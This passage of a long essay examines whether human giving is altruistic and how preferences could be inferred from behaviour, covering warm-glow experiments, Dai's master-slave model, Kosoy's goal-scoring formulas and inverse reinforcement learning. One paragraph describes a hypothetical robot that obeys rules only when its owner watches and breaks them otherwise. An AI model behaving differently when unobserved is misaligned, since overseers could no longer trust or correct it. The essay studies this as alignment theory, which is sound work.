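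In a laboratory experiment Andreoni published in 1993, a tax reduced giving by about 71 per cent of the amount taxed, which suggests a mixture of motives. The result depends heavily on how experimenters describe the tax. Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Rachel Johnston found in 2005 that crowding out was close to zero when they presented the charity's share as part of the starting position, and nearly complete when they made clear that the money came from the participants. Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie varied how much a children's charity received from other sources, and concluded in 2017 that warm glow was real but weak, and that concern for what the charity could do explained most of the giving.

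Data on real charities are harder to interpret. Andreoni and Abigail Payne estimated in 2011 that each dollar of government grants to a charity reduced private donations by about 75 cents. Almost all of this drop occurred because charities that received grants did less fundraising, so the estimate is more informative about charities than about donors.

In 2007, William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart scanned the brains of 19 women while money moved from their accounts to a food bank. Brain areas associated with reward became more active even when the women had no choice about the payment, and more active still when they gave voluntarily. The extra activity during voluntary giving fits warm glow. The response to compulsory payments is harder for an egoist to explain, because the women had done nothing to be proud of. If Butler was right about pleasure, they were pleased because they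 already wanted the food bank to have the money.

### A drive for approval

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems modelled on the brain might behave, proposes that pride in doing good comes from one of the brain's built-in rewards, which also include the reward for eating when hungry. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he calls it Approval Reward and says it responds to what other people feel about us. When Anna talks to her friend Zoe, she feels good if Zoe is pleased with her and bad if Zoe is annoyed. The same reward operates when Zoe is somewhere else and Anna only imagines what she would think. Byrnes guesses that most people experience this thousands of times a day.

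This explains why people seek credit and status, and why they take pride in following rules when nobody is watching. Byrnes contrasts people with a robot whose owner presses a reward button whenever he notices it obeying a rule. The robot would learn to want its owner to notice it obeying, and it would break the rule when he wasn't looking. Anna is different because her reward depends on her own thoughts and plans, which her brain can access even if nobody else knows about them. Byrnes thinks people are proud of roughly the desires that would impress their friends and heroes if those friends and heroes could read minds.

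The theory fits Jordan and Rand's anonymous experiments on outrage, but it is still a hypothesis. Byrnes attributes the reward to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus whose existence he has inferred, and he says the details are not yet worked out. Some of his examples could also have other explanations. He thinks someone saving for a car is mostly enjoying immediate pride in her plan, but she may just want the car.

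A value can be unselfish even if a drive like this produced it. Suppose Anna's grandmother admired people who fed the hungry, and Anna still feels proud when she imagines her grandmother watching her at the shelter. Her motive is selfish if she helps only to feel that pride, but unselfish if years of pride have left her wanting the hungry to eat. To find out which, we could apply Batson's method and offer her the pride without the work, perhaps by giving her a false memory of a week at the shelter.

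Byrnes's theory suggests that Anna would often refuse the false memory, because the grandmother she imagines can see her reasons and would not admire someone who took it. So a drive that rewards Anna for having admirable motives discourages her from caring only about admiration. Her refusal wouldn't quite prove that she cares about the hungry, because she might refuse only because she imagines her grandmother's disapproval. It would help to know whether she would still go to the shelter if she came to admire people who despise charity. If she wouldn't, her concern may have been sincere while it lasted, but it depended on whom she admired. We would expect Dai's preference alteration to work this way, and it is a different problem from selfishness.

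Byrnes attributes some kindness to approval, but he attributes compassion to a related reward that responds to other people's feelings in general. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, he contrasts people who have such drives with companies, which cooperate through contracts, collateral and audits without caring about one another's profits. He says the drives make friendship and compassion ends in themselves. He adds that some sociopaths lack these drives and still do very well, so people can cooperate with others without caring about them.

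### What people report, and people who give away a kidney

According to Nautilus' *People Really Want to Be Good*, a survey of almost a million people found that the vast majority act altruistically out of interest in other people's well-being. *Altruistic, More than Reputational Concerns, Drive Legacy Motives, Values, and Aspirations* (Bae, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the article, combined existing surveys of 904,516 people in over 100 countries. Respondents answered questions about how they want others to remember them, what they hope for in life and what they value, but no one was asked why they had helped someone.

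On average, people rated statements such as "I want my life to impact others in a positive way" at 5.67 and statements about wanting to be remembered at 4.95, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The gap for life goals was about one and a half standard deviations, but Bae and colleagues counted personal growth, relationships and, in many samples, physical health as altruistic goals. Wanting to be healthy is selfish in the sense used here. In the World Values Survey, which covered 78 countries, people cared more about helping those nearby and looking after the environment than about success, wealth and having a good time, though there was little or no difference in Tunisia, Algeria and Pakistan. In a separate sample of students, South Koreans rated the self-centred values higher.

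Bae and colleagues argue that ordinary respondents weren't only trying to look good, because they would then have given the same answers as two groups who had much larger gaps than anyone else on the questions about being remembered. One group was people who had given a kidney or part of their liver to a stranger. The other was effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and often donate a large part of their income.

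This shows that the answers contain some information, but not that ordinary people's answers are accurate, because people may exaggerate moderately. If everyone added a point to their true score, the donors would still score highest. Differences between countries don't rule out exaggeration either, since what sounds good may also vary between them.

Evidence about behaviour is more useful. In the ISSEP interview *Stylianos Syropoulos on legacy motivations*, one of the researchers describes a study in which people who wanted to have a good effect on the future behaved in more environmentally friendly ways whether or not others could see them. Those who mainly wanted to be remembered did so only when others could see them, and were less environmentally friendly than average in private. So people's reports about their own motives can help predict who will behave well in private.

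The organ donors are also hard for the egoist to explain. Bae and colleagues say that donors go through clinical evaluations of their motives and can't expect publicity, and that some meet with suspicion when they tell people about the donation. A donor may still feel proud for the rest of her life, but an egoist who takes pride as her motive would have to explain why she needs so much more of it than other people that she would undergo surgery to get it.

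*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, compared 65 such donors with 119 effective altruists and 176 other people of similar backgrounds. The three groups did not differ in how strongly they endorsed caring for others and avoiding harm, so you can't tell whether someone would give a stranger a kidney from her saying that caring is important. The donors and effective altruists extended moral concern to more kinds of people and animals than the third group did, and agreed more strongly that we should help others impartially. Of the three groups, effective altruists put the least weight on loyalty to family, and donors put the most weight on loyalty to one's own group.

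In 2017, Kruti Vekaria and colleagues found a similar difference in choices about money. Most people will give up much less for a stranger than for a close friend. The amount kidney donors would give up fell much more slowly as the other person became more distant. If Kosoy is right that most people care little about those who are far from them, donors seem to be an exception, differing from other people mainly in how far their concern extends.

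## If a mind hides its motives from itself, whose preferences count?

On Byrnes's theory, people take pride in motives that their heroes would admire. A more cynical possibility is that part of the mind picks those motives because they are useful and hides its reasons from the rest. Someone could then sincerely want to help others for their own sake while another part of her wanted only to get ahead. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, Dai (2009) described a simple agent like this as a test for anyone who hopes to extract people's preferences and state them precisely. He asked whose preferences they would extract from it.

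### An altruist wins an election

Dai's agent has two parts. A hidden part, the "master", wants health, sex, status and power, and these wants never change. A conscious part, the "slave", does all the talking and acting. It wants pleasure, freedom from pain and whatever else the hidden part makes it want. The hidden part can't act directly, so it gets its way by handing out pleasure and pain and by rewriting the conscious part's goals. The conscious part notices only that some things feel good and that its interests change from time to time. A number theorist might suddenly decide that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics and philanthropy, with no idea that he is doing it for status. (Dai later said he had been thinking of Bertrand Russell.)

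Suppose Ruth runs for mayor because she wants to house the city's homeless. Her hidden part gave her that wish because it attracts voters and allies. Ruth doesn't know this, and she is telling the truth when she says she wants power only to help others. Once she has won and her position is safe, the wish is no longer useful, and her hidden part replaces it. Ruth now cares less about homelessness and very much wants a second term. Dai thinks his model explains why power so easily corrupts people who honestly sought it for good reasons.

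Suppose a machine could do one of three things for Ruth: house 500 people without anyone learning she was involved, build a smaller shelter with her name over the door, or make sure nobody can remove her from office. The scores below are invented, but they fit Dai's description.

| | Anonymous housing | Named shelter | Secure office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden part, before and after the election | 0 | 6 | 10 |
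| Conscious part, before | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Conscious part, after | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Dai considers three rules for deciding what such an agent wants. They give these results for Ruth.

| Whose preferences the machine follows | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| The whole agent's, which come down to the hidden part's | Secure office | Secure office |
| The conscious part's | Anonymous housing | Secure office |
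| A compromise that adds the two scores | Named shelter | Secure office |

Only the whole-agent rule gives the same answer before and after the election, and as a candidate, Ruth would have found that answer appalling. After the election all the rules agree, so a machine that first observed Ruth in office would detect no conflict in her. The compromise also depends on how much weight each part gets. Before the election, the named shelter comes out best only if the hidden part gets between 33 and 64 per cent of the weight, and the model does not determine what that weight should be.

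### The case for the hidden part

A chess program may contain a routine that looks for ways to capture the queen, but we wouldn't say the program wants queens for their own sake. Dai makes a similar argument for the whole-agent rule. Ruth's hidden part gave her conscious part a concern for the homeless as a means to power, so perhaps that concern isn't her real preference, just as capturing queens isn't the program's.

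Some economists reach a similar conclusion from what people do. In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. Caplan supposes that the man sincerely prefers alcohol to his family. The man can keep drinking whether or not he admits this, but he won't admit it, because people pity a drunk who calls himself a fool and are horrified by one who says he likes whiskey better than his children.

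Commenters also discussed Caplan's view that even compulsive hand-washing is a preference, because the person would stop if someone held a gun to his head. One objection was that a man with a broken foot would also climb stairs at gunpoint, but we wouldn't conclude that his foot is fine. His climbing shows that he is able to, but he would still rather have a working foot.

Dai had his own doubts about the whole-agent rule. Ruth's hidden part isn't conscious, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The hidden part also isn't fully in control. If Ruth the candidate had a powerful AI, she could tell it to house the homeless and switch it on before her hidden part removed her wish to house them.

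Yudkowsky doubted that there is a master to consult. Evolution shaped the influences on us, but it has no plans for us now, so he called people "slaves with dead masters". He thought these influences make surprisingly little sense as anyone's strategy outside the conditions in which our ancestors lived. Dai answered that by "master" he meant an unconscious part of a living mind, whose goals stay constant while its methods change. But other points in the discussion favour Yudkowsky. If a hidden planner could switch off pain that didn't serve its goals, torture wouldn't hurt. People also put far more talent into mathematics than the status they could gain would justify, which looks less like a plan than a general tendency to become absorbed in whatever other people encourage.

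### The case for the conscious part

Dai objects that if we follow the conscious part, the answer depends on when we ask. In October Ruth wants the homeless housed, but by the following spring she wants a second term, and it seems wrong for so much to depend on the date. One commenter didn't see this as a problem, because chance also has a lot to do with whom we fall in love with, and we don't love them any less for it.

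Another commenter pointed out that if someone had permanently fixed a young boy's conscious goals, he would still value sweets and video games and think girls were icky. The reply was that for the boy, growing up was a disaster, "tantamount to death". Anyone who follows the conscious part therefore has to either stop people from growing up or find a way to tell growth from corruption. Ruth's own opinion won't help tell them apart, because her change of heart probably felt to her like growing up.

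Alexander's 2009 post argues that the conscious mind's preferences are the ones that count. He compares two explanations of akrasia, or failing to do what you think best. According to the Naive Theory, a drunk really wants to stop, and an unconscious force takes over his actions. According to the Cynic's Theory, he really wants to drink, and his conscious mind sends out false signals. Alexander argues that these are the same theory, because in both, the conscious mind determines what the man says and the unconscious mind determines what he does. Their supporters differ only in which mind they sympathize with and call real. Alexander sides with conscious minds because they have experiences, can reason and respond to morality. He says unconscious minds don't, so he sees no reason to care what they think.

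He also gives a reason to doubt that people with akrasia are simply lying. He has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone. Dieters don't reach for the cupcakes as soon as they are alone, or if they do, they feel guilty. He admits he could be saying this to impress his readers.

Alexander (2010), in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, tries to explain why people sometimes act on their ideals and sometimes don't. He compares the conscious mind to a public relations agency that believes what it tells the public. If its statements never affected what the person did, other people would notice, and eventually so would the conscious mind. So the hidden part of the mind allows some good deeds, depending on how valuable the reputation is, how much the deed would add to it and how much money or effort it would take. A man in love with a woman who admires environmentalists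 might give a few dollars to save the rainforest. The hidden part also benefits if the conscious mind reasons badly, because otherwise the conscious mind might work out that someone who cares about rainforests should cycle to work.

In Dai's model, the conscious part controls what the agent does. Alexander thinks the hidden part does, and the conscious part only believes it is in charge. As evidence, he mentions that people whose limbs move because of magnetic brain stimulation invent plausible reasons for the movement. The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn Ruth's hidden goals. If Dai is right, Ruth the candidate would house people in secret if she could, so neither her words nor her actions would reveal those goals until she changed. If Alexander is right, she would help only as much as she needed to maintain her reputation and her good opinion of herself, and a close observer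 could have seen this before the election.

Some readers didn't recognise themselves in Alexander's description. One had never felt divided and argued that being unaware of some mental activity doesn't make it a second mind. Another thought evolution could have made people better liars much more easily than it could have built a separate, honest spokesman. Alexander conceded that his theory sounds crazy, but thought the facts about human behaviour were crazy enough to require it.

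Alexander made a stronger argument in 2011, when he distinguished preferences from urges. On his account, a man on a diet has only an urge to eat the cookie in front of him, because he wouldn't press a button that moved a cookie from the shop to his stomach, and he would happily press one that removed the urge. A boy who wants to be an astronaut has a preference, because he would press a button that made him one and refuse to press one that removed the wish. Alexander thinks it makes no sense to negotiate with urges, although it may be wise to give in to small ones occasionally to prevent larger ones.

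This test works well for cookies, but it doesn't help with Ruth. Dai defines her hidden part as pursuing status and power in every situation, so its goals pass. Her altruism also passes while she has it, because as a candidate she would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to the homeless. Alexander's argument is good if real people have only urges. But if they have unconscious planners like Dai's, they have two sets of genuine preferences, and Alexander would need a further reason to ignore one of them.

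### Hanson's compromise

Dai associated the compromise with Robin Hanson and said he didn't understand the reason for it. Hanson explained in the comments that the two parts conflict because the hidden part adjusts the conscious part's goals slowly and imprecisely, and the conscious part can't anticipate the changes. Both would benefit if the conscious part's goals needed less adjustment. If Ruth had wanted from the beginning to do some good and be admired for it, she would have had less to give up when she won.

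But Hanson also noted that hypocrisy helps people win allies, so someone whose mind is at peace with itself may lose support by being more honest. A candidate who admits she wants a shelter named after her might lose to one who sincerely wants nothing for herself.

Hanson's explanation gives the conscious and hidden parts of a mind a reason to compromise when they have to live together, but it gives no reason for an AI to consider the hidden part. Dai asked whether the conscious part would owe the hidden part any consideration if the conscious part could take over completely, for instance by building an AI with goals of its own choosing. Hanson replied that neither part can function without the other unless someone redesigns the whole mind, and that he hardly knew where to begin in judging such a redesign. Another commenter said that he would decide as the conscious part, and would count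 the hidden part's wishes only as far as he sympathised with them. This still counts only the conscious part's preferences, even if those include sympathy for the hidden part. Lotz (2011) models the unconscious as a second rational agent with its own objectives and information, but that doesn't settle how much each agent should count.

### Changed preferences and false ones

Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether it matters that a motive is unconscious. In *Preferences > Awareness*, Hanson asks why he should have to say whether people signal deliberately, when economists rarely say whether the behaviour they explain is deliberate. In *Consciousness is All-Important*, Caplan quotes Hanson's point that hunger is only the proximate cause of eating, and answers that standard signalling models assume people dislike sending the signal, so how they feel about it matters. Hanson may be right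 if we only want to explain Ruth's career, but to know whether to believe her, we have to ask what she was aware of.

In 2020, Dai distinguished preference alteration, where a person's preferences actually change, from preference falsification, where the person only pretends they have. This distinction addresses the question without assuming a hidden planner in the mind. He thinks guilt is how it feels when social rewards are changing one's preferences. A commenter added that the change can also feel like pride.

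The economist Timur Kuran popularized the term "preference falsification" in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his account, people decide what to say in public by considering how it will affect the outcome, how others will react and how much they value being honest. One voice rarely affects the outcome, so they usually have to choose between approval and honesty. Suppose ten citizens all dislike their government, but most are afraid to protest until others do. One will protest alone. Two will join once there are two protesters, and the others need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten. The first person protests alone, because everyone else needs at least two protesters. But if one of those who needed two becomes a little braver and needs only one, she joins, which brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Kuran used an example like this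 to explain why communist governments in eastern Europe that had looked secure fell within months in 1989.

A collapse like that is possible only if people have kept their private preferences. If the citizens had come to love the government, one person's courage would not have led others to follow. So one way to tell falsification from alteration is to see what people say soon after the penalty for honesty disappears. Falsification can also lead to alteration. Kuran argued that people who hide their views deprive others of facts and arguments, so children may sincerely believe what their parents only professed.

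Ruth's rival, Martin, makes the same promises but privately wants only the job. Whichever of them wins will forget about the homeless, so their public records would be identical, even though Martin was lying and Ruth wasn't. A broken promise is therefore weak evidence that the promise was insincere. We could have told them apart before the election by offering each a secret chance to house people. In Dai's model, Ruth would have taken it and Martin would have turned it down.

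Preference alteration makes moral talk a poor predictor of what someone will want later, but only preference falsification misstates what she wants when she speaks. Ruth's self-deception is harder to classify. Her speeches were true if her conscious preferences are the real ones, but if the hidden part's goals are her real preferences, she wanted power all along and the speeches were false, even if she meant them. Facts about Ruth's brain couldn't settle this unless we had already decided whose preferences count.

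One commenter thought Dai's account of preference change was too narrow because it traced the change to the effort of pretending. Someone who dislikes the smell of coffee can grow to like it without ever pretending to, and someone may come to support the local team because he trusts the people who told him to. In these cases, social influence is just part of how people learn what to want.

### Norms that people make their own

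In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) separates what people value from what others have taught them to call good. He thinks you can discover your values by imagining things and noticing which of them feel "yummy", or fill you with longing. He uses "goodness" to mean the messages people spread about what others should value. These messages often fail to change what people long for. For example, a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality usually remains attracted to men but also becomes ashamed or lonely. Wentworth advises people to follow their actual values, after checking which parts of conventional goodness are useful. He warns that someone who ignores all of it may end up broke, in prison or without friends.

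Byrnes replied that Wentworth had left out the norms that people make their own. He imagined a 12-year-old girl who arranges her pillows at night in a way nobody taught her. She also loves wearing a crop top with giant sweatpants, a style she picked up from celebrities and older teenagers, and she would be insulted if you told her she liked it only because she was copying others. When her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, she rolls her eyes. Both the style and the lesson about kindness came from other people, but only the style has become something she wants.

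Wentworth accepted this. He said that the style is one of her values if it appeals to her on its own, but if she mostly feels anxiety or a longing to be liked, then she values being liked. This is close to Dai's distinction between changing preferences and falsifying them. A girl who has come to love the clothes has changed her preferences, while one who claims to love them in order to fit in is falsifying hers. Dai pointed out that such changes can go deep, since some communists longed for communism so much that they endured torture for it.

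So people can have real values that they learned from others. It is less clear that longing is a good test of which values are real. One commenter said he values helping sick friends but feels mostly annoyed when he thinks about bringing them groceries. Another said that a new relationship is more exciting than a ten-year one, though he values the older one much more.

Another objection is that Wentworth's definition puts the gay man in the same position as a heroin addict, since both long for something their society condemns and both may hate themselves for it. The commenter who raised this thought the two men differ in what they want to want. On this view, the addict is right that he would rather not want heroin, while the gay man is mistaken if he thinks he would rather not want men. Wentworth thinks heroin can overwrite a person's values. He thinks people usually have good reason to avoid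 that beforehand, but once it has happened, he sees no particular reason, from the person's own point of view, to undo it.

By that reasoning, Ruth the mayor has no reason to recover the altruism that Ruth the candidate would have fought to keep. Asking what she wants to want doesn't restore that altruism, because her hidden part could have rewritten those desires too. In Dai's model, for example, the agent likes pleasure but would refuse a brain wire that produced it all day, and doesn't quite know why. The hidden part would get no status or power from the wire, so it gave the conscious part an aversion to it.

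Dai also asked Wentworth about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals although everyone has taught him it is wrong. Wentworth replied that the sadist would have practical reasons to stop, such as keeping his friends. But he accepted that if almost everyone enjoyed torturing animals, then by the standard of their own values, people should do it. Even a perfect test for real values would therefore not settle whether anyone should act on them.

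### Is there a true self underneath?

Dai, Alexander and Wentworth mostly disagree about where to look for a person's real preferences. In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* (2015), the economist Robert Sugden doubts that consistent preferences need exist at all. He criticizes colleagues who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes that conceal consistent preferences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Sugden says this amounts to imagining a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in an error-prone psychological shell.

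One of Sugden's examples is an experiment in which people chose a snack to eat a week later. They were more likely to pick something filling and unhealthy if they were hungry when they chose, though their hunger then had no bearing on the following week. Hunger draws attention to the ways a Mars bar is better than an apple. To find out which snack someone "truly" prefers, we would have to say how much attention each feature deserves, and Sugden sees no neutral way to do this. We can't give every feature equal attention, because we would first have to decide whether being healthy and being slim are one feature or two.

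Sugden makes the same point about a model by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer. Suppose a man rates a French wine at 9 out of 10 and an Austrian wine at 6. In a shop they cost $20 and $10. The French wine is one and a half times as good but twice as expensive, so the price stands out and he buys the Austrian. In a restaurant they cost $50 and $40. The French wine is only one and a quarter times as expensive, so its quality stands out and he orders it. The economists call such effects distortions of his rational preferences. But the prices and ratings alone determine what stands out, so the model explains the direction of the switch equally well whichever wine he rationally prefers. Sugden concludes that the "true" preference does nothing to explain the man's choices.

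Ruth's story may not need a hidden part either. During the campaign she visits shelters every week and thinks a lot about the people in them. As mayor she spends her days with donors and rivals. She may have cared about both the homeless and her career all along, with her surroundings determining which got more of her attention. In that case there is no master whose preferences the whole-agent rule could count, and there may be no exact answer to how much she cares about the homeless without specifying her situation. This is also a problem for Kosoy, who thinks people have largely fixed values beneath the ones they profess.

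Unconscious influences could still be real. Cunningham (2017) argues in *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* that they are most visible when people compare two options. For example, someone may want to treat men and women alike but unconsciously prefer men. But such a bias can affect choices without belonging to a second agent with a complete set of goals.

Sugden's argument also doesn't show that people have no stable preferences. His examples are close choices in which each option is better in some way, and he reports that experience removes some inconsistencies but not others. Ruth might waver for years between helping the homeless and winning a second term, yet never want the shelters to burn down, whatever her mood or company. A machine could rely on that preference even if it could never rank everything else she cares about. Sugden would judge policies by the opportunities they give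 people, which doesn't require anyone's choices to be consistent.

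## Can preferences be defined precisely without trusting what people say?

When Kosoy said that most people's "true intrinsic values" give some weight to others' happiness, Dai asked her what the phrase meant. She said it meant the values "relative to which a person seems most like a rational agent". This definition requires only a way to compare possible goals by how well each makes sense of what the person does, and we can make that comparison without believing anything the person says about their values. Sugden would doubt that there is a rational agent inside each person, but the definition doesn't require a perfectly rational one.

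### Scoring a goal

Kosoy has proposed several formal versions of this idea. *PreDCA*, another researcher's explanation of her plan for aligning AI systems, gives a simple one:

score of U = 2^−K(U) ÷ P(U)

Here U is a utility function that the person might have. K(U) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that calculates it. Each extra bit halves the score, so simpler utility functions score higher, other things being equal. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation, including situations that never arise. P(U) is the chance that a policy picked at random would do at least as well as the person's own policy, judged by U. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the probability that the person has that utility function.

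Suppose you watch a strong chess player without knowing what she is trying to do. The goal of winning might take 100 bits to describe, and perhaps one in 2^300 random ways of playing would win as often as she does. Winning then scores 2^300 / 2^100, or 2^200. The goal of losing takes about as many bits to describe, but nearly every random player would lose at least as often as she does, so it scores only about 1 / 2^100, or 2^−100. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why skill is evidence of a goal.

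Kosoy uses the same chance, P(U), to measure intelligence in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, her theory of agents that are part of the physical world they reason about. Her measure is minus the logarithm of P(U), so each halving of P(U) adds one bit of skill. The logarithm of a goal's score is then the person's skill at achieving the goal minus the length of the goal's description. For the chess player, that is 300 − 100 = 200 bits.

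The result depends on how we pick the random policies. Suppose a program that copies Anna's brain takes a billion bits, and Anna makes two billion yes-or-no choices in her life. If every sequence of choices is equally likely, a random policy has one chance in 2^2,000,000,000 of matching all her choices. The goal "do exactly what Anna's brain would do" therefore gets two billion bits for skill, loses one billion for its description, and may outscore every ordinary goal she pursues imperfectly. A reader of *PreDCA* raised this objection. Making policies with short programs more likely solves the problem. Anna's own policy then turns up about once in 2^1,000,000,000 tries, and the goal of copying her scores only about 1.

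*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of her research, contains a related measure:

g = L − K(U, M)

M stands for the person's prior beliefs, and K(U, M) is the length of the shortest description of her goal and beliefs together. L is the length of the shortest program that would do at least as well as she does, given that goal and those beliefs. Kosoy looks for the U and M that maximize g. The beliefs matter for someone like Anna, who may keep her money because she thinks the charity would waste it. A very short program that does nothing is as good as a rock by any standard, so g for a rock is never much above zero. Kosoy doesn't know whether this measure always agrees with the one based on chance.

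A commenter pointed out that g might also be low for a very capable agent. A program that tries every possible plan and picks the best is short, although it might take longer than the age of the universe to run. If such a program counts, L is small however skilful the agent is. Kosoy replied that she was well aware of this and regards the present measure as a toy model. She expects a realistic version to account for computation. One version she sketched penalizes a program for its length, running time and memory use, and for the time and memory needed to produce it.

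### Moral talk as something to explain

In these formulas, saying something is an action like any other. Martin, the candidate who promised to house the homeless but privately wanted only the job, makes moving speeches and turns down a secret chance to house people. A goal of housing the homeless would explain the speeches but not the refusal, while a goal of winning the election explains both. We can reach this conclusion without deciding whether to trust what Martin says, just as we can work out what a chess player wants without asking her.

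We still take what people say into account. When Anna tells a waiter that she wants soup, the simplest goal that explains her words is that she wants soup, since she would gain nothing by asking for something else. When she tells her friends that she cares about the poor, wanting to help the poor explains her words, but so does wanting her friends' admiration. Her statement therefore does little to show which goal she has, so we have to look at other things she does.

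Kosoy's definition also doesn't depend on her opinion about what people are like. If Anna goes to great trouble to help strangers who will never hear of her, and chooses whatever helps them most, a goal that includes their welfare will score well. Someone who rejects the signalling hypothesis could accept the definition and expect it to reveal a lot of altruism.

Self-deception is harder, because Anna's false belief about herself may never show in her outward behaviour. Kosoy's later theory covers agents that also run computations and observe the results, and it includes these inner steps in the agent's policy. She speculates that it would treat some of a person's mental life the same way. We would then have to explain Anna's private thought that she is generous along with her behaviour, but we wouldn't have to accept it as true just because she believed it.

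All of this concerns Anna's complete policy, which nobody has seen. An observer who has seen only a few of her choices can learn much less.

### One gift, seen and unseen

Suppose a gift costs Anna 10 units of her own good and brings a stranger 30. If people see her give, her better reputation is worth 8 to her. In the formula U = S + w × O, a seen gift changes her utility by

−10 + 8 + 30w

and an unseen gift changes it by

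−10 + 30w.

Suppose she gives only when someone sees her. If she chooses well, the first sum is at least zero, so w is at least 1/15, and the second is at most zero, so w is at most 1/3. With these figures, she must care somewhat about the stranger even though she gives only when seen, because the gain to her reputation offsets only 8 of the 10 units she gives up, and concern for the stranger has to make up the other 2.

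If the gain in reputation is worth 10 or more to her, however, the lower bound on w disappears, because she would give when seen even if w were zero. Her refusal to give in private still shows that w is at most 1/3, but nothing she has done shows that she cares at all. Whether the same behaviour is evidence of altruism therefore depends on how much she values her reputation. We can't just ask her, because her answer would affect her reputation too.

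We can learn more by offering her several unseen gifts. Each costs her 10, but they bring strangers different amounts.

| What Anna does | What it implies about w |
|---|---|
| Keeps her money when a stranger would gain 30 | At most 1/3 |
| Keeps her money when a stranger would gain 60 | At most 1/6 |
| Gives when a stranger would gain 100 | At least 1/10 |

These choices put w between 1/10 and 1/6, whatever her reputation is worth to her. We can then use her public choices to estimate the value of her reputation. If she gives in public when a stranger would gain 20 but not when he would gain 10, a better reputation must be worth between about 6.7 and 9 to her. Without her unseen choices, we could explain the same public choices by a high w and no concern for reputation, or by a tiny w and a great deal of concern.

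The calculation depends on what Anna believes and on what counts as her own good. If she thinks an unseen gift has a one in four chance of being discovered, she expects 2 units of reputation from it, and the range for w becomes 0.08 to 0.13. She might also feel proud of a gift nobody sees, and that pride has to be included in the sum. If it is worth 10 or more, the lower bound disappears again, for the same reason as before.

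Even with the right beliefs, her choices only narrow w to a range. Every w strictly between 1/10 and 1/6 makes exactly these private choices best. If we consider only these choices, skill can't separate the candidates, so Kosoy's formula would rank weights with shorter descriptions higher. For example, it would rank 1/8 above 0.1372 only because 1/8 is easier to write down.

Under her formula, a simple habit is also weak evidence of caring. "Always give" is a very short program, so a policy chosen at random, with short programs favoured, will quite often do the same. The evidence would be much better if Anna gave whenever the money would help and kept it whenever the charity would waste it, because few simple programs would do that.

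### Behaviour fits too many goals

Working out w from Anna's gifts is a small example of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns numbers to actions and their results, and a machine learns to act in ways that earn high rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and tries to recover the reward function. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their two reasons for studying it, which were to model how people and animals learn and to build machines that perform well in a particular domain. Engineers now use it to help self-driving cars handle situations that the human driving examples didn't cover.

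*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) asks a slightly different question from Kosoy's. It asks how far a system is pursuing a goal at all, and treats this as separate from finding the goal, which is what inverse reinforcement learning does. Kosoy's measure covers both questions. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues similarly combined them by calculating the probability that something is an agent with a goal and not "just a device". They also gave simpler goals a higher starting probability, and assumed that an agent usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random.

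Some uncertainty about goals is harmless. For example, doubling every number in Anna's utility function doesn't change her choices. Watching her in more situations can remove other kinds of uncertainty, as the unseen gifts did. But so far, we have always assumed that she chooses well when inferring her w. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we can learn without that assumption.

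Many methods allow for mistakes by assuming that people are rational apart from random noise. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If giving is worth 1 unit more to Anna than keeping her money, she should give about 73 per cent of the time. If she means to give but forgets ten times in a row, the chance of this under the model is about two in a million, and anyone using it will probably conclude that she doesn't want to give. People make systematic mistakes, and anyone who assumes that all mistakes are random will take them for preferences.

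Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's good reasoning, biases and forgetfulness. They first prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. So if we know nothing about Anna's planner, her behaviour doesn't rule out any goal.

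More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy and can predict everything she will do. The uncertainty can be very harmful. Suppose a machine has to press one of two buttons for Anna. One is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but the machine has no information about which is which. Pressing the wrong button leaves her 2 units worse off than pressing the right one. If the machine tosses a coin, her expected loss is 1 unit, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a machine does, there is some reward function by which its loss is at least half the worst loss possible.

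The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. It seems needlessly complicated to suppose that Anna wants to starve and eats lunch by mistake every day. But Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that simplicity doesn't pick out the sensible explanation. Any reward function and planner that fit Anna must together contain enough information to reproduce her policy, so their combined description can't be much shorter than the policy's own. Some silly explanations come very close to that minimum:

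- Anna wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.
- Anna wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, for no further reason.
- Anna wants to do anything except what she does, and she always picks the action she wants least.

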